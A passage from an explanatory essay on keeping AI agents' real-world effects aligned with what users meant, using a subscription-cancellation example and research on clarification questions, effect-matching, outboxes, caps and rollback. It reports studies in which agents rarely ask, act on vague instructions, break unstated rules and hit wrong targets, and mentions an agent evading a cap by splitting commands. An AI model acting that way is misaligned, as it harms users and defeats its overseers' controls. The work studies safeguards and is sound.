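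Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in three formally verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16. None was in the complicated protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many faults in their protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to networks, disks and other programs, where developers had wrongly assumed, for example, that no message would arrive twice. Three were in the verification tools, including one that could let any program pass if the proving software crashed. The other two were in specifications.

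One of those specifications did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The system did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled its protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, it still passed verification. The system's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood it, the technical term for their guarantee did not include this requirement. Even specialists in formal proofs had understood the same term differently. A specification for refunds with the same gap would allow an agent to pay a customer twice after a lost reply.

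In a column that egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Fonseca and colleagues' results only partly fit that claim, since most of the 16 faults were in unverified code. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 faults are too few to estimate general rates.

### What a single run can refute

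A dry run can show that an action breaks a specification only if the violation is visible in that run. A related limit applies to monitors, programs that watch another program and stop it before it breaks a rule. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids something that happens at a definite point in a run and that no later step can put right. "Never send a customer's password to anyone" is a safety property, because a monitor can block the step that would send it.

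"Every inactive customer's subscription eventually ends" is not a safety property, because an unfinished run might still comply. Adding a deadline makes it checkable. If the subscriptions must end before the agent commits its changes, a script can check them just before the commit. A dry run is useful because it reaches that point without making anything permanent.

A monitor also has to be able to prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's theory by separating actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. Suppose the company promises to end a subscription within a day of a customer's request. A monitor can block the agent's commands, but it can't stop time from passing. It can therefore detect a missed deadline but not prevent it.

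*Enforceable Security Policies* explains that a set of runs satisfies an ordinary property if every run in it passes the same test separately. Other requirements concern how runs relate to each other. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named these hyperproperties, and they include many rules about information flow.

Suppose the choice of customers must not depend on who receives a disability discount. The list of 412 names can't show whether it did, even if it contains many people with the discount, because they may simply log in less. The rule is that for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in the discount field,

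result(D) = result(D′)

A company can look for violations by changing that field in a copy of the database and repeating the dry run. If the list changes, the action breaks the rule, but an unchanged list shows only that the rule held for one pair of databases out of a vast number.

Running the same command twice would also miss some violations. The login-based command never mentions the discount, but the agent may have looked at the discount field before deciding which command to write. To test for that, the company has to give the agent the original instruction several times on each copy, because the agent's behavior can vary by chance from run to run.

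### Why prohibitions are cheaper to state than goals

The subscription postcondition contains both a prohibition and a goal:

N(s) ⇒ I(s)

A(s) ∧ I(s) ⇒ N(s)

The prohibition rules out ending the subscription of any customer who is not inactive. The goal is to end every active subscription whose customer is inactive. Written this way, both depend on the disputed word "inactive", so the prohibition is no easier to state than the goal.

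Many useful prohibitions don't use the word, including the ban on deleting customer records, which Ruth and Omar both accept. The company can also forbid agents to change prices or cancel subscriptions paid a year in advance. It can write these rules once and apply them to every task, while each new instruction needs its own goal. Even an incomplete list of prohibitions can prevent some harm, and a script can often detect a violation at the step where it happens.

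But prohibitions alone make a weak specification, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. They can also be too strict, like the bank's list of allowed tools. The prohibition that would protect Omar's 382 customers, "cancel nobody who has paid in the last 90 days", would stop Ruth's agent from doing what Ruth wants.

A limit on the number of cancellations suits both managers better. The company could require an agent to confirm with the manager what "inactive" means before cancelling more than 100 subscriptions. Omar's 37 cancellations would go through without confirmation if the agent defined "inactive" by payments. The 412 cancellations would wait for confirmation, which would take Ruth a minute and give Omar a chance to correct the definition.

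## Can trial runs help find out what the user meant?

A dry run of the login-based command can't show whether Ruth or Omar typed the instruction. But the agent can dry-run two commands, one for each reading, find the customers whose results differ, and ask the manager about one of them. The information about intent still comes from the manager, but the dry runs make the question short and easy to answer.

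### Comparing readings by their effects

The agent first writes down several readings of the instruction and a command for each. Software then takes over:

1. It runs every command on its own copy of the same data.
2. It groups the commands that have the same effects.
3. If there is only one group, the agent goes ahead.
4. If there are several, it finds a case on which they differ and asks the user about it.
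5. It drops the readings that the answer rules out and repeats the last two steps.

In the subscription case, the login and payment lists differ on 389 customers: 382 who pay but don't log in and 7 who log in but don't pay. Asking about one of the 30 customers on both lists wouldn't help, because Ruth and Omar would both say yes. So the software asks about one of the 389: "Dana Hill last logged in five months ago but paid on Monday. Should her subscription end?" Ruth says yes and Omar says no. If these are the only two readings, either answer also settles the other 388 customers.

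A manager might also mean customers who have neither logged in nor paid, or customers who have failed to do at least one of the two. A second question, about a customer called Lee who logged in yesterday but hasn't paid for five months, is enough to tell all four readings apart.

| Meaning of "inactive" | Cancellations | End Dana's? | End Lee's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No login** | 412 | yes | no |
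| **No payment** | 37 | no | yes |
| **Neither** | 30 | no | no |
| **At least one missing** | 419 | yes | yes |

This resembles comparing independently written versions of a program in software testing. But the agent deliberately writes competing interpretations of the request, so the method doesn't depend on two agents happening to disagree.

In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) tested a similar method on 120 questions about sales data. Each question had one unclear choice of meaning and three doubts about duplicate records, which gave 16 combinations. When the system asked the user about all four, 79% of its questions could not have changed the answer. Running the combinations first cut the number of questions to the user from four per task to about 0.8, without causing any wrong answers. A system that ran one combination and never asked was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. However, the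 simulated users always told the truth, and the right combination was always among the 16.

### When a question is worth the trouble

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general rule: ask only if the expected improvement from the answer is greater than the cost of the question to the user. Suppose there are two readings, and the likelier one has probability p. Acting on the wrong one does harm C, and a question costs c. Acting on the likelier reading then costs (1 − p)C on average. If the user answers correctly, asking costs only c, so the agent should ask when

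c < (1 − p)C

If p is again 0.8 and each wrongly cancelled customer costs the company $20, wrongly cancelling 382 of them costs $7,640, so acting on the login reading costs $1,528 on average. A question that takes a minute of the manager's time costs perhaps a dollar or two. Even if 999 managers in 1,000 meant logins, acting would cost $7.64 on average. But if the two readings differed on only one customer, acting with p = 0.8 would cost $4 on average, so the question would save only two or three dollars. The dry runs also help the agent decide whether to ask, because they show how many customers the two readings differ on.

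*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that when the user can correct an action, acting can also provide information, because the correction shows what the user wanted. An agent that sorts files into folders might reasonably start sorting and let the user move a few back. But in the subscription example, the billing program would have emailed 412 customers before anyone corrected the mistake.

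Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and the likely answers. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the rule still depends on the model's estimate of p. If the model assigns zero probability to any meaning other than logins, the calculated value of asking will be zero.

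### TiCoder

The best-known test of this approach with real people is TiCoder, a system for programmers who use AI to write code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed result. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the programmer the test that divides the programs most evenly. If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test's score is

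min(a, b) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means the programs split evenly, so either answer removes half of them. The question about Dana scores 1 because it divides the four readings two against two. A score of 0 means the programs all agree, as the readings do about the 30 customers on both lists.

In one example, a programmer wants a function that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder prompts the programmer to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The programmer meant exactly two words and answers no, so TiCoder discards every program that accepts three. The programmer can answer without reading any code.

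Fifteen people took part in the study, six from industry and nine from universities. (Lahiri calls them all professional developers.) Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task came with five programs, four faulty AI-written ones and one correct reference solution. Participants had to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which one. One assistant just showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests and asked whether each result was right, and a third asked participants to supply the results themselves.

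| | No questions | Yes or no | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements** | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| **Average time** | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| **Mental load (out of 100)** | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load.

Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to check, because correct answers left only three or four. That can't explain much of it, since it would raise a random guess's chance of success only from 20% to 25–33%. The tests also gave people something concrete to think about. Participants without them struggled to ask about an unclear task until they made up their own example.

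The study was small, and the researchers explained each task until participants understood it. The study therefore shows that people can check examples against a goal they already understand, which is roughly Omar's position when someone asks him about Dana. It is weaker evidence about people who haven't decided what they want.

Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On one set of problems, a version of GPT-4 got 67% right on its first attempt, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. More questions could not have raised this above 87%, because none of the model's 100 programs was correct for the other 13% of problems.

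### Whether agents notice that they should ask

Agents often don't ask questions, even when an instruction leaves out something important. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 software problems and gave the problems to six models from 2024 and 2025. The models almost never asked questions without encouragement. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly distinguished vague tasks from complete ones 89% of the time, while Qwen 3 Coder still never asked. Requiring the models to ask raised success on the vague tasks by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code before asking, and needed about four questions to learn roughly what Qwen 3 Coder learned with six. An agent working for Omar should check the company's handbook before asking questions.

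Later experiments found that models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions on vague office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have changed something.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four kinds of agent software. On vague tasks, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three kinds of software and in 26.6% with the fourth. Failures were hardest to see when the instructions left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the missing rule every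 time they finished. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised success on these tasks from zero to only 3.2%. The same agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, so the gain is small because they hardly ever asked.

Agents also take little account of how much damage a mistake would do, although the cost rule requires them to. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on infrastructure tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems. Depending on the combination, they asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 9.6% affected a wrong object when the instruction named its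 target exactly, and 75.1% did when the instruction used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

Asking the user questions can greatly improve a model's accuracy on database requests. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 171 vague requests. It answered 22.8% correctly without asking anything and 74.3% when it could question a simulated user. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of asking, because the researchers kept only requests that the model could answer once it had all the missing details. Even so, the model asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average request.

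Requiring the model to ask more questions raised accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, but many were wasted. With ten, an average request included 2.9 questions about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. When Li and colleagues told the model to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 but asked only 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to stop. They then had software track the planned questions and block the final query until the model had asked or deliberately dropped each one. This raised the share of ambiguities it asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%.

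Comparing effects should help with these failures, because the software asks the user whenever the results differ, even if the model is confident. The model still has to produce the competing readings, but there is evidence that it often can. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four models on requests such as "the average rental price per day". If two films each cost $6, one for two days and the other for six, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. The models could usually calculate either figure when asked for it specifically. When given the open request, they returned both in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could calculate both.

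When a model first decided whether a request was ambiguous and then worked out each reading separately, it produced every reading for 29 to 63 percentage points more of the ambiguous requests. In simulated conversations, showing all the answers also took fewer user turns than asking a clarifying question. An agent can't carry out two conflicting actions, but it can preview both, so Omar could choose between "End 412 subscriptions (no login for 90 days)" and "End 37 subscriptions (no payment for 90 days)".

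### How the method can go wrong

The agent's list of possible meanings may not include the right one. Suppose the agent considers only how long ago customers last logged in, and is choosing between cutoffs of 60, 90 and 120 days. It asks Omar whether to cancel the subscriptions of two customers who both paid last week, one who last logged in 75 days ago and one who last logged in 100 days ago. Omar correctly says no to both, so the agent concludes that he means 120 days and cancels the subscriptions of hundreds of paying customers. Omar needs a way to reply "none of these" or "no, because she pays", and he should still see the chosen meaning in the final preview.

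Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, asked eleven students with no experience of SQL to look at tiny databases and choose the right result for a question. Their choices indicated which of a model's candidate queries was correct. This raised accuracy from 59% for the model alone to 75%, the same as the database experts who had originally written the queries. The right query was among the candidates for only 88% of questions, and the students chose the right result 72% of the time.

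If a user gives one wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program. Participants made more of these mistakes when they had to supply a result than when they judged a proposed one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. Zhong and colleagues lowered the probability of queries that conflicted with an answer instead of discarding them, so that later answers could correct a mistake.

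Unreliable answers can make a question useless. Suppose managers' yes-or-no answers were also right only 72% of the time, and 80 of 100 managers meant logins. About 14 of the 20 who meant payments would say so, but about 22 of the 80 who meant logins would say payments by mistake. If both kinds of error did equal harm, the agent would do better to assume logins whatever the manager said. Omar should be far more reliable about his own wishes than students were about other people's questions. But some of the students found the work boring, and a manager who faces many such questions may stop reading them, as people do with approval prompts.

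Two readings of a request can also give the same result on the current data. Liang and colleagues give the example of a request for total revenue when completed orders come to $100 and one pending order has no amount recorded. The total is $100 whether or not the pending order is counted. If someone later enters $50 for that order, counting it makes the total $150. The researchers also took 1,206 pairs of queries, each pair representing two readings of one question, and swapped two values in the database. In 424 of the pairs, the two queries gave the same result before the swap and different results after it.

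If both commands would cancel the same subscriptions and the action runs only once, the agent often doesn't need to ask which one the manager meant. The difference does matter if the data changes before the real run, or if the company saves the command and runs it every month. The agent should then also compare the commands on altered copies of the data. If they treat every real customer the same way, it should ask about an invented customer they would treat differently. Zhong and colleagues built their tiny databases for this purpose. When simulated users always answered correctly, up to three questions about such databases identified the right query 91% of the time, compared with 86% for a single question about the existing sample databases, which had 33,295 records on average.

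## How can actual effects be held to what was approved?

Suppose the question about Dana has led Omar to correct the agent, and he has approved a list of 37 cancellations. The run can still go wrong if the agent sends an old version of its command, a customer pays in the meantime, or the database makes extra changes automatically. Software therefore has to compare the actual effects with the approved ones, preferably before the actual effects become permanent.

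### Comparing the effects with an approved list

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that makes this comparison. In the paper's main example, an agent has to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database contains a trigger, a small program that runs whenever certain data changes. The agent's command succeeds, but the trigger also adds a notification to another table, which nobody approved.

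EffectMatch handles the update as follows:

1. Before the run, the approving party fixes a list A of permitted changes. Here A has one entry, the invoice's change from "pending" to "paid".
2. The system ties A to the current state of the task and to a single run. If someone blocks the vendor after the approval, or the agent tries to use the approval twice, the system refuses.
3. It checks every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can neither observe nor block one of them, it doesn't run the command.
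4. It runs the command in a database transaction and keeps the transaction open.
5. It records all the changes in a list E, including those that triggers make.
6. It compares E with A and reaches one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What happens to the open transaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | The record is complete and E = A | The system commits it |
| **Diverged** | The record is complete and E ≠ A | The system rolls it back |
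| **Indeterminate** | The system can't establish that the record is complete | The system rolls it back |

For invoice 4711, E contains the update and the notification, so the verdict is "diverged". The rollback removes the notification and returns the invoice to "pending". EffectMatch also saves the verdict so that a program reconciling the accounts later doesn't act on the command's apparent success.

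Anything not listed in A must stay unchanged, so A also serves as a frame condition. The protection depends on how detailed the lists are. If A and E record only "37 updates to the subscriptions table", cancelling any 37 customers' subscriptions would match, so the lists need to include the customers' names and the new values.

Unlike a dry run on a copy, this check examines the same transaction that the system later commits. EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the commit, so other programs can't change their data in between. Those programs can wait a fraction of a second, but not a weekend for Omar's approval, so he has to approve the list before the run. If one of the 37 customers pays after he approves it, the command will cancel only 36 subscriptions and EffectMatch will roll them back, although 36 is now the right number. Omar will then have to approve a new list.

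### Where the list comes from

The approved list must not come from the agent's own call. If software derived A from the login-based command, A and E would contain the same 412 cancellations, and the verdict would be "exact" for both Ruth and Omar. Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation. A list derived from the command could still expose the trigger's notification, because the command doesn't mention it. A list taken from a dry run on an exact copy of the database would not, because the trigger would also run on the copy and add the notification to A.

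EffectMatch therefore checks who supplied the list of approved effects. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the approval with one that listed the same effects but came from an untrusted source. EffectMatch rejected it in all 20 runs, while a version without the source check accepted it in all 20.

Writing the list independently takes work. In one test, a customer had ordered a phone, which had been delivered, and a phone case, which hadn't shipped, and asked to cancel whatever could still be cancelled. A call to "cancel order" doesn't specify that the phone stays on the order or how much money the customer gets back. The researchers wrote a separate calculation that cancelled only the case and refunded its price of 35 to the original payment methods. When they raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

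In Omar's case, someone in the accounts department could write a separate query for customers who have not paid in 90 days. Writing it would mean doing much of the agent's job, but the company could reuse the query every quarter.

### How well the comparison works

Zhang and colleagues wrote approvals by hand for 12 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times correctly and three times with each of four planted faults: a missing change, a repeated change, a wrong value and an extra change. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 gave a wrong result. In the other nine, repeating a change made no difference.

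| Method | Correct runs saved (of 36) | Wrong results saved (of 117) | Harmless repeats blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No check** | 36 | 117 | 0 |
| **Discard the result after a tool error** | 36 | 117 | 12 |
| **EffectMatch** | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Checking for errors was worse than useless here. It let every wrong result through and blocked some good ones.

A larger test used 206 public tasks, again with three runs of each version. EffectMatch saved all 618 correct runs and none of the 492 wrong results. Each approved list came from an earlier correct run of the same task, so the test shows that the comparison works but not that anyone could have written the lists in advance.

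Another test involved 108 runs by live agents, half of them with EffectMatch. The agents reached the right result every time, so EffectMatch had no mistakes to catch. At first, EffectMatch failed to save three correct results because the agent had not signalled that it was finished. The researchers added an automatic signal and repeated those runs successfully.

The 12 tasks with independent approvals also leave out the hardest part of Omar's problem, since the researchers excluded requests with unresolved choices. In one of three further database tasks, the detailed steps implied nine employees, but the last sentence gave the number as ten. The researchers settled on nine, which EffectMatch could then enforce, but it had no way to resolve the contradiction itself.

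The comparison does add information that a review of the command lacks. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before the run, but one in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed what was visible and let both actions through in 8 pairs, so it allowed 8 of the harmless actions and stopped 30 of the harmful ones. Any reviewer with the same information who allows x harmless actions can stop at most 38 − x harmful ones. Observing the effects separated all 38 pairs. Observing the effects can't separate Ruth's command from Omar's, because the effects are the same and only the approved lists differ.

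### Checking a whole task before anything leaves

Comparing actions one at a time can miss harm that several steps cause together, as when an agent copied a configuration file containing a secret key and later published the folder. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back the effects of a whole task. The system puts file changes into "shadow state", a private version of the files that the agent can keep working with, and puts outgoing messages into an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one.

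In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to the team based on the summary. A filter that searches the message for the key could miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can trace the message back to the log and block the message if the recipients have no right to the secret. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the whole chain of steps against the company's rules, then either saves the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

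Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without a safeguard, all 45 caused a forbidden effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected 5 more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

The researchers designed the workflows themselves. Each one broke a rule that someone could state in advance, such as a ban on leaking secrets or deleting too many files, and none depended on a misread instruction. The login-based cancellation would pass these checks unless the company had also set a limit on cancellations.

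An outbox doesn't suit every task. If an agent has to ask a supplier for a price before it can place an order, it can't continue until the question has gone out.

### What software can hold back and what it can undo

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because the agent can cancel them later, but holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. This cancellation, called compensation, may be incomplete, since the hotel can still charge a fee.

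Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should never have gone out because the task had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan. Every method in the table also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 500 |
| **Compensation alone** | 400 |
| **Restarting from a saved point** | 200 |
| **Atomix** | 0 |
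| **Atomix with email wrongly marked as reversible** | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but only after the researchers configured them specifically for email. The last row shows how much the results depend on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

Atomix checks that a task has finished and doesn't conflict with other agents' work. Whether the result is right is left to a separate check, which a company can attach just before the commit and which could compare the effects with an approved list. Without such a check, the login-based cancellation would finish normally and Atomix would send all 412 emails.

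In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that produced it. Their system would let an agent act, then give the user a way to reverse the action. For a database, it can hold a transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, or have a language model write a command that reverses it.

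Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reversal written by a model is not guaranteed to work. In the subscription case, a command that reactivated every cancelled subscription would also restart subscriptions for customers who had chosen to leave, and charge them. A safer reversal would name the 412 customers and restore each one's saved status. Even then, some of them may have already read the email and signed up with a competitor.

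| Effect | Can software hold it back? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in the company's own database** | Yes, in an open transaction | Usually, if the company saved the old values |
| **Email** | Yes, in an outbox | No, apart from a brief recall period in some services |
| **Hotel booking** | Only if the hotel accepts provisional bookings | Often, for a fee |
| **Payment through an outside service** | It can hold the request, but can't inspect the result first | Only with a refund |
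| **Reading a private file** | Yes, by refusing access | No |
| **Movement of a machine** | It can hold the command, but can't inspect the result first | Sometimes, with another movement |

When an outside service can't hold a change for inspection, EffectMatch can only restrict the request and check the result afterwards. In 40 test runs on GitHub, someone else changed an issue's title after the agent's request. EffectMatch detected the mismatch every time and stopped the next step, but the new title remained.

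An action with several irreversible effects can also fail halfway. If the email service fails after sending 200 of the 412 messages, 200 customers will already have received theirs. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent this unless the tools themselves support a joint commit.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an effect happened. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that control physical devices, where a device can acknowledge a command without carrying it out, or carry it out after the agent has stopped waiting. A robot that has tried to place an object in a cabinet, but has no evidence that it succeeded, should look before trying again. If the cabinet door has closed since the robot opened it, the robot needs to reopen it. Likewise, an agent whose refund request gets no reply should check with the payment service whether the refund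 went through before requesting it again.

### Caps and gradual rollout

Patil and colleagues suggest limiting the possible damage from irreversible effects. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or trust it to order a pizza but not to use a bank account. Setting such limits doesn't require knowing exactly what the user meant.

A spending cap works the same way. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treasury request that allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC to a named recipient. The company's day-to-day policy, which can tighten the company's basic rules but never loosen them, lowers the limit to 9,000. The agent proposes to send 7,500, which is within both limits.

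The company could allow at most 50 cancellations a day. Omar's 37 would go through at once. If the agent used the login-based command instead, at most 50 paying customers would lose their subscriptions on the first day. At $20 each, that limits the loss to $1,000 instead of $7,640. But Ruth would have to wait nine days for her 412. The cap has to cover all the agent's commands together, or the agent could get around it by splitting a large command into nine smaller ones. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues' system tracks the remaining budgets when an agent changes its plan.

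A cap is more useful if someone looks at the results before the next batch. Software developers often release a new version to a few users first, which they call a canary release, and Wu and colleagues list canary conditions among the requirements that a software deployment might have to meet. The company could start with 20 of the 412 customers, chosen at random. About 19 of them would be paying customers. If each of those complains with probability r, the chance of at least one complaint is

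1 − (1 − r)^19

which is 86% when r is 10%. Omar would then probably learn of the mistake after losing 19 paying customers instead of 382.

Complaints are an imperfect guide to what the manager wanted. Ruth's customers might complain just as much, even though she meant to cancel their subscriptions. The 7 customers the agent missed would have no reason to complain to Omar. The company should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to ask the manager, and should not take silence as approval.

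### When the approval is the mistake

Wu and colleagues' main proposal, EBL-Core, is a set of rules for turning an agent's proposed action into permission to act. A trusted person or system first turns the user's request into an "intent object", a structured record of what the agent may do, within which limits and for how long. Software then checks that the fully specified action fits this record, that company policy allows it, and that the required evidence is valid. If so, it issues a single-use permission for that exact action. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

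The EBL-Core paper states that tying an action to an intent object does not show that the object is right. Suppose someone misunderstands a request and enters the wrong recipient for a payment. EBL-Core can detect if the agent later substitutes another recipient, but it can't detect the original mistake without a corrected record, or a policy or evidence that reveals the error.

EffectMatch depends on its approved list in the same way. For Omar, the possible outcomes are:

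| Approved list | Command cancels | Verdict | Result for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **37 without a payment** | the same 37 | exact | He gets what he wanted |
| **37 without a payment** | 412 without a login | diverged | The rollback saves 382 paying customers |
| **412 without a login** | the same 412 | exact | 382 paying customers lose their subscriptions, and 7 others keep theirs |
| **412 without a login** | 37 without a payment | diverged | The rollback undoes what he wanted |

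Omar could easily end up with the wrong list. He might click "approve" on a preview that shows only the number 412, or the company's software might automatically interpret "inactive" as no login for 90 days. In either case the approval would be genuine, up to date and valid for one run. EffectMatch would then ensure the agent cancelled all 412 subscriptions and changed nothing else, and an outbox would hold the emails until the cancellations had gone through.
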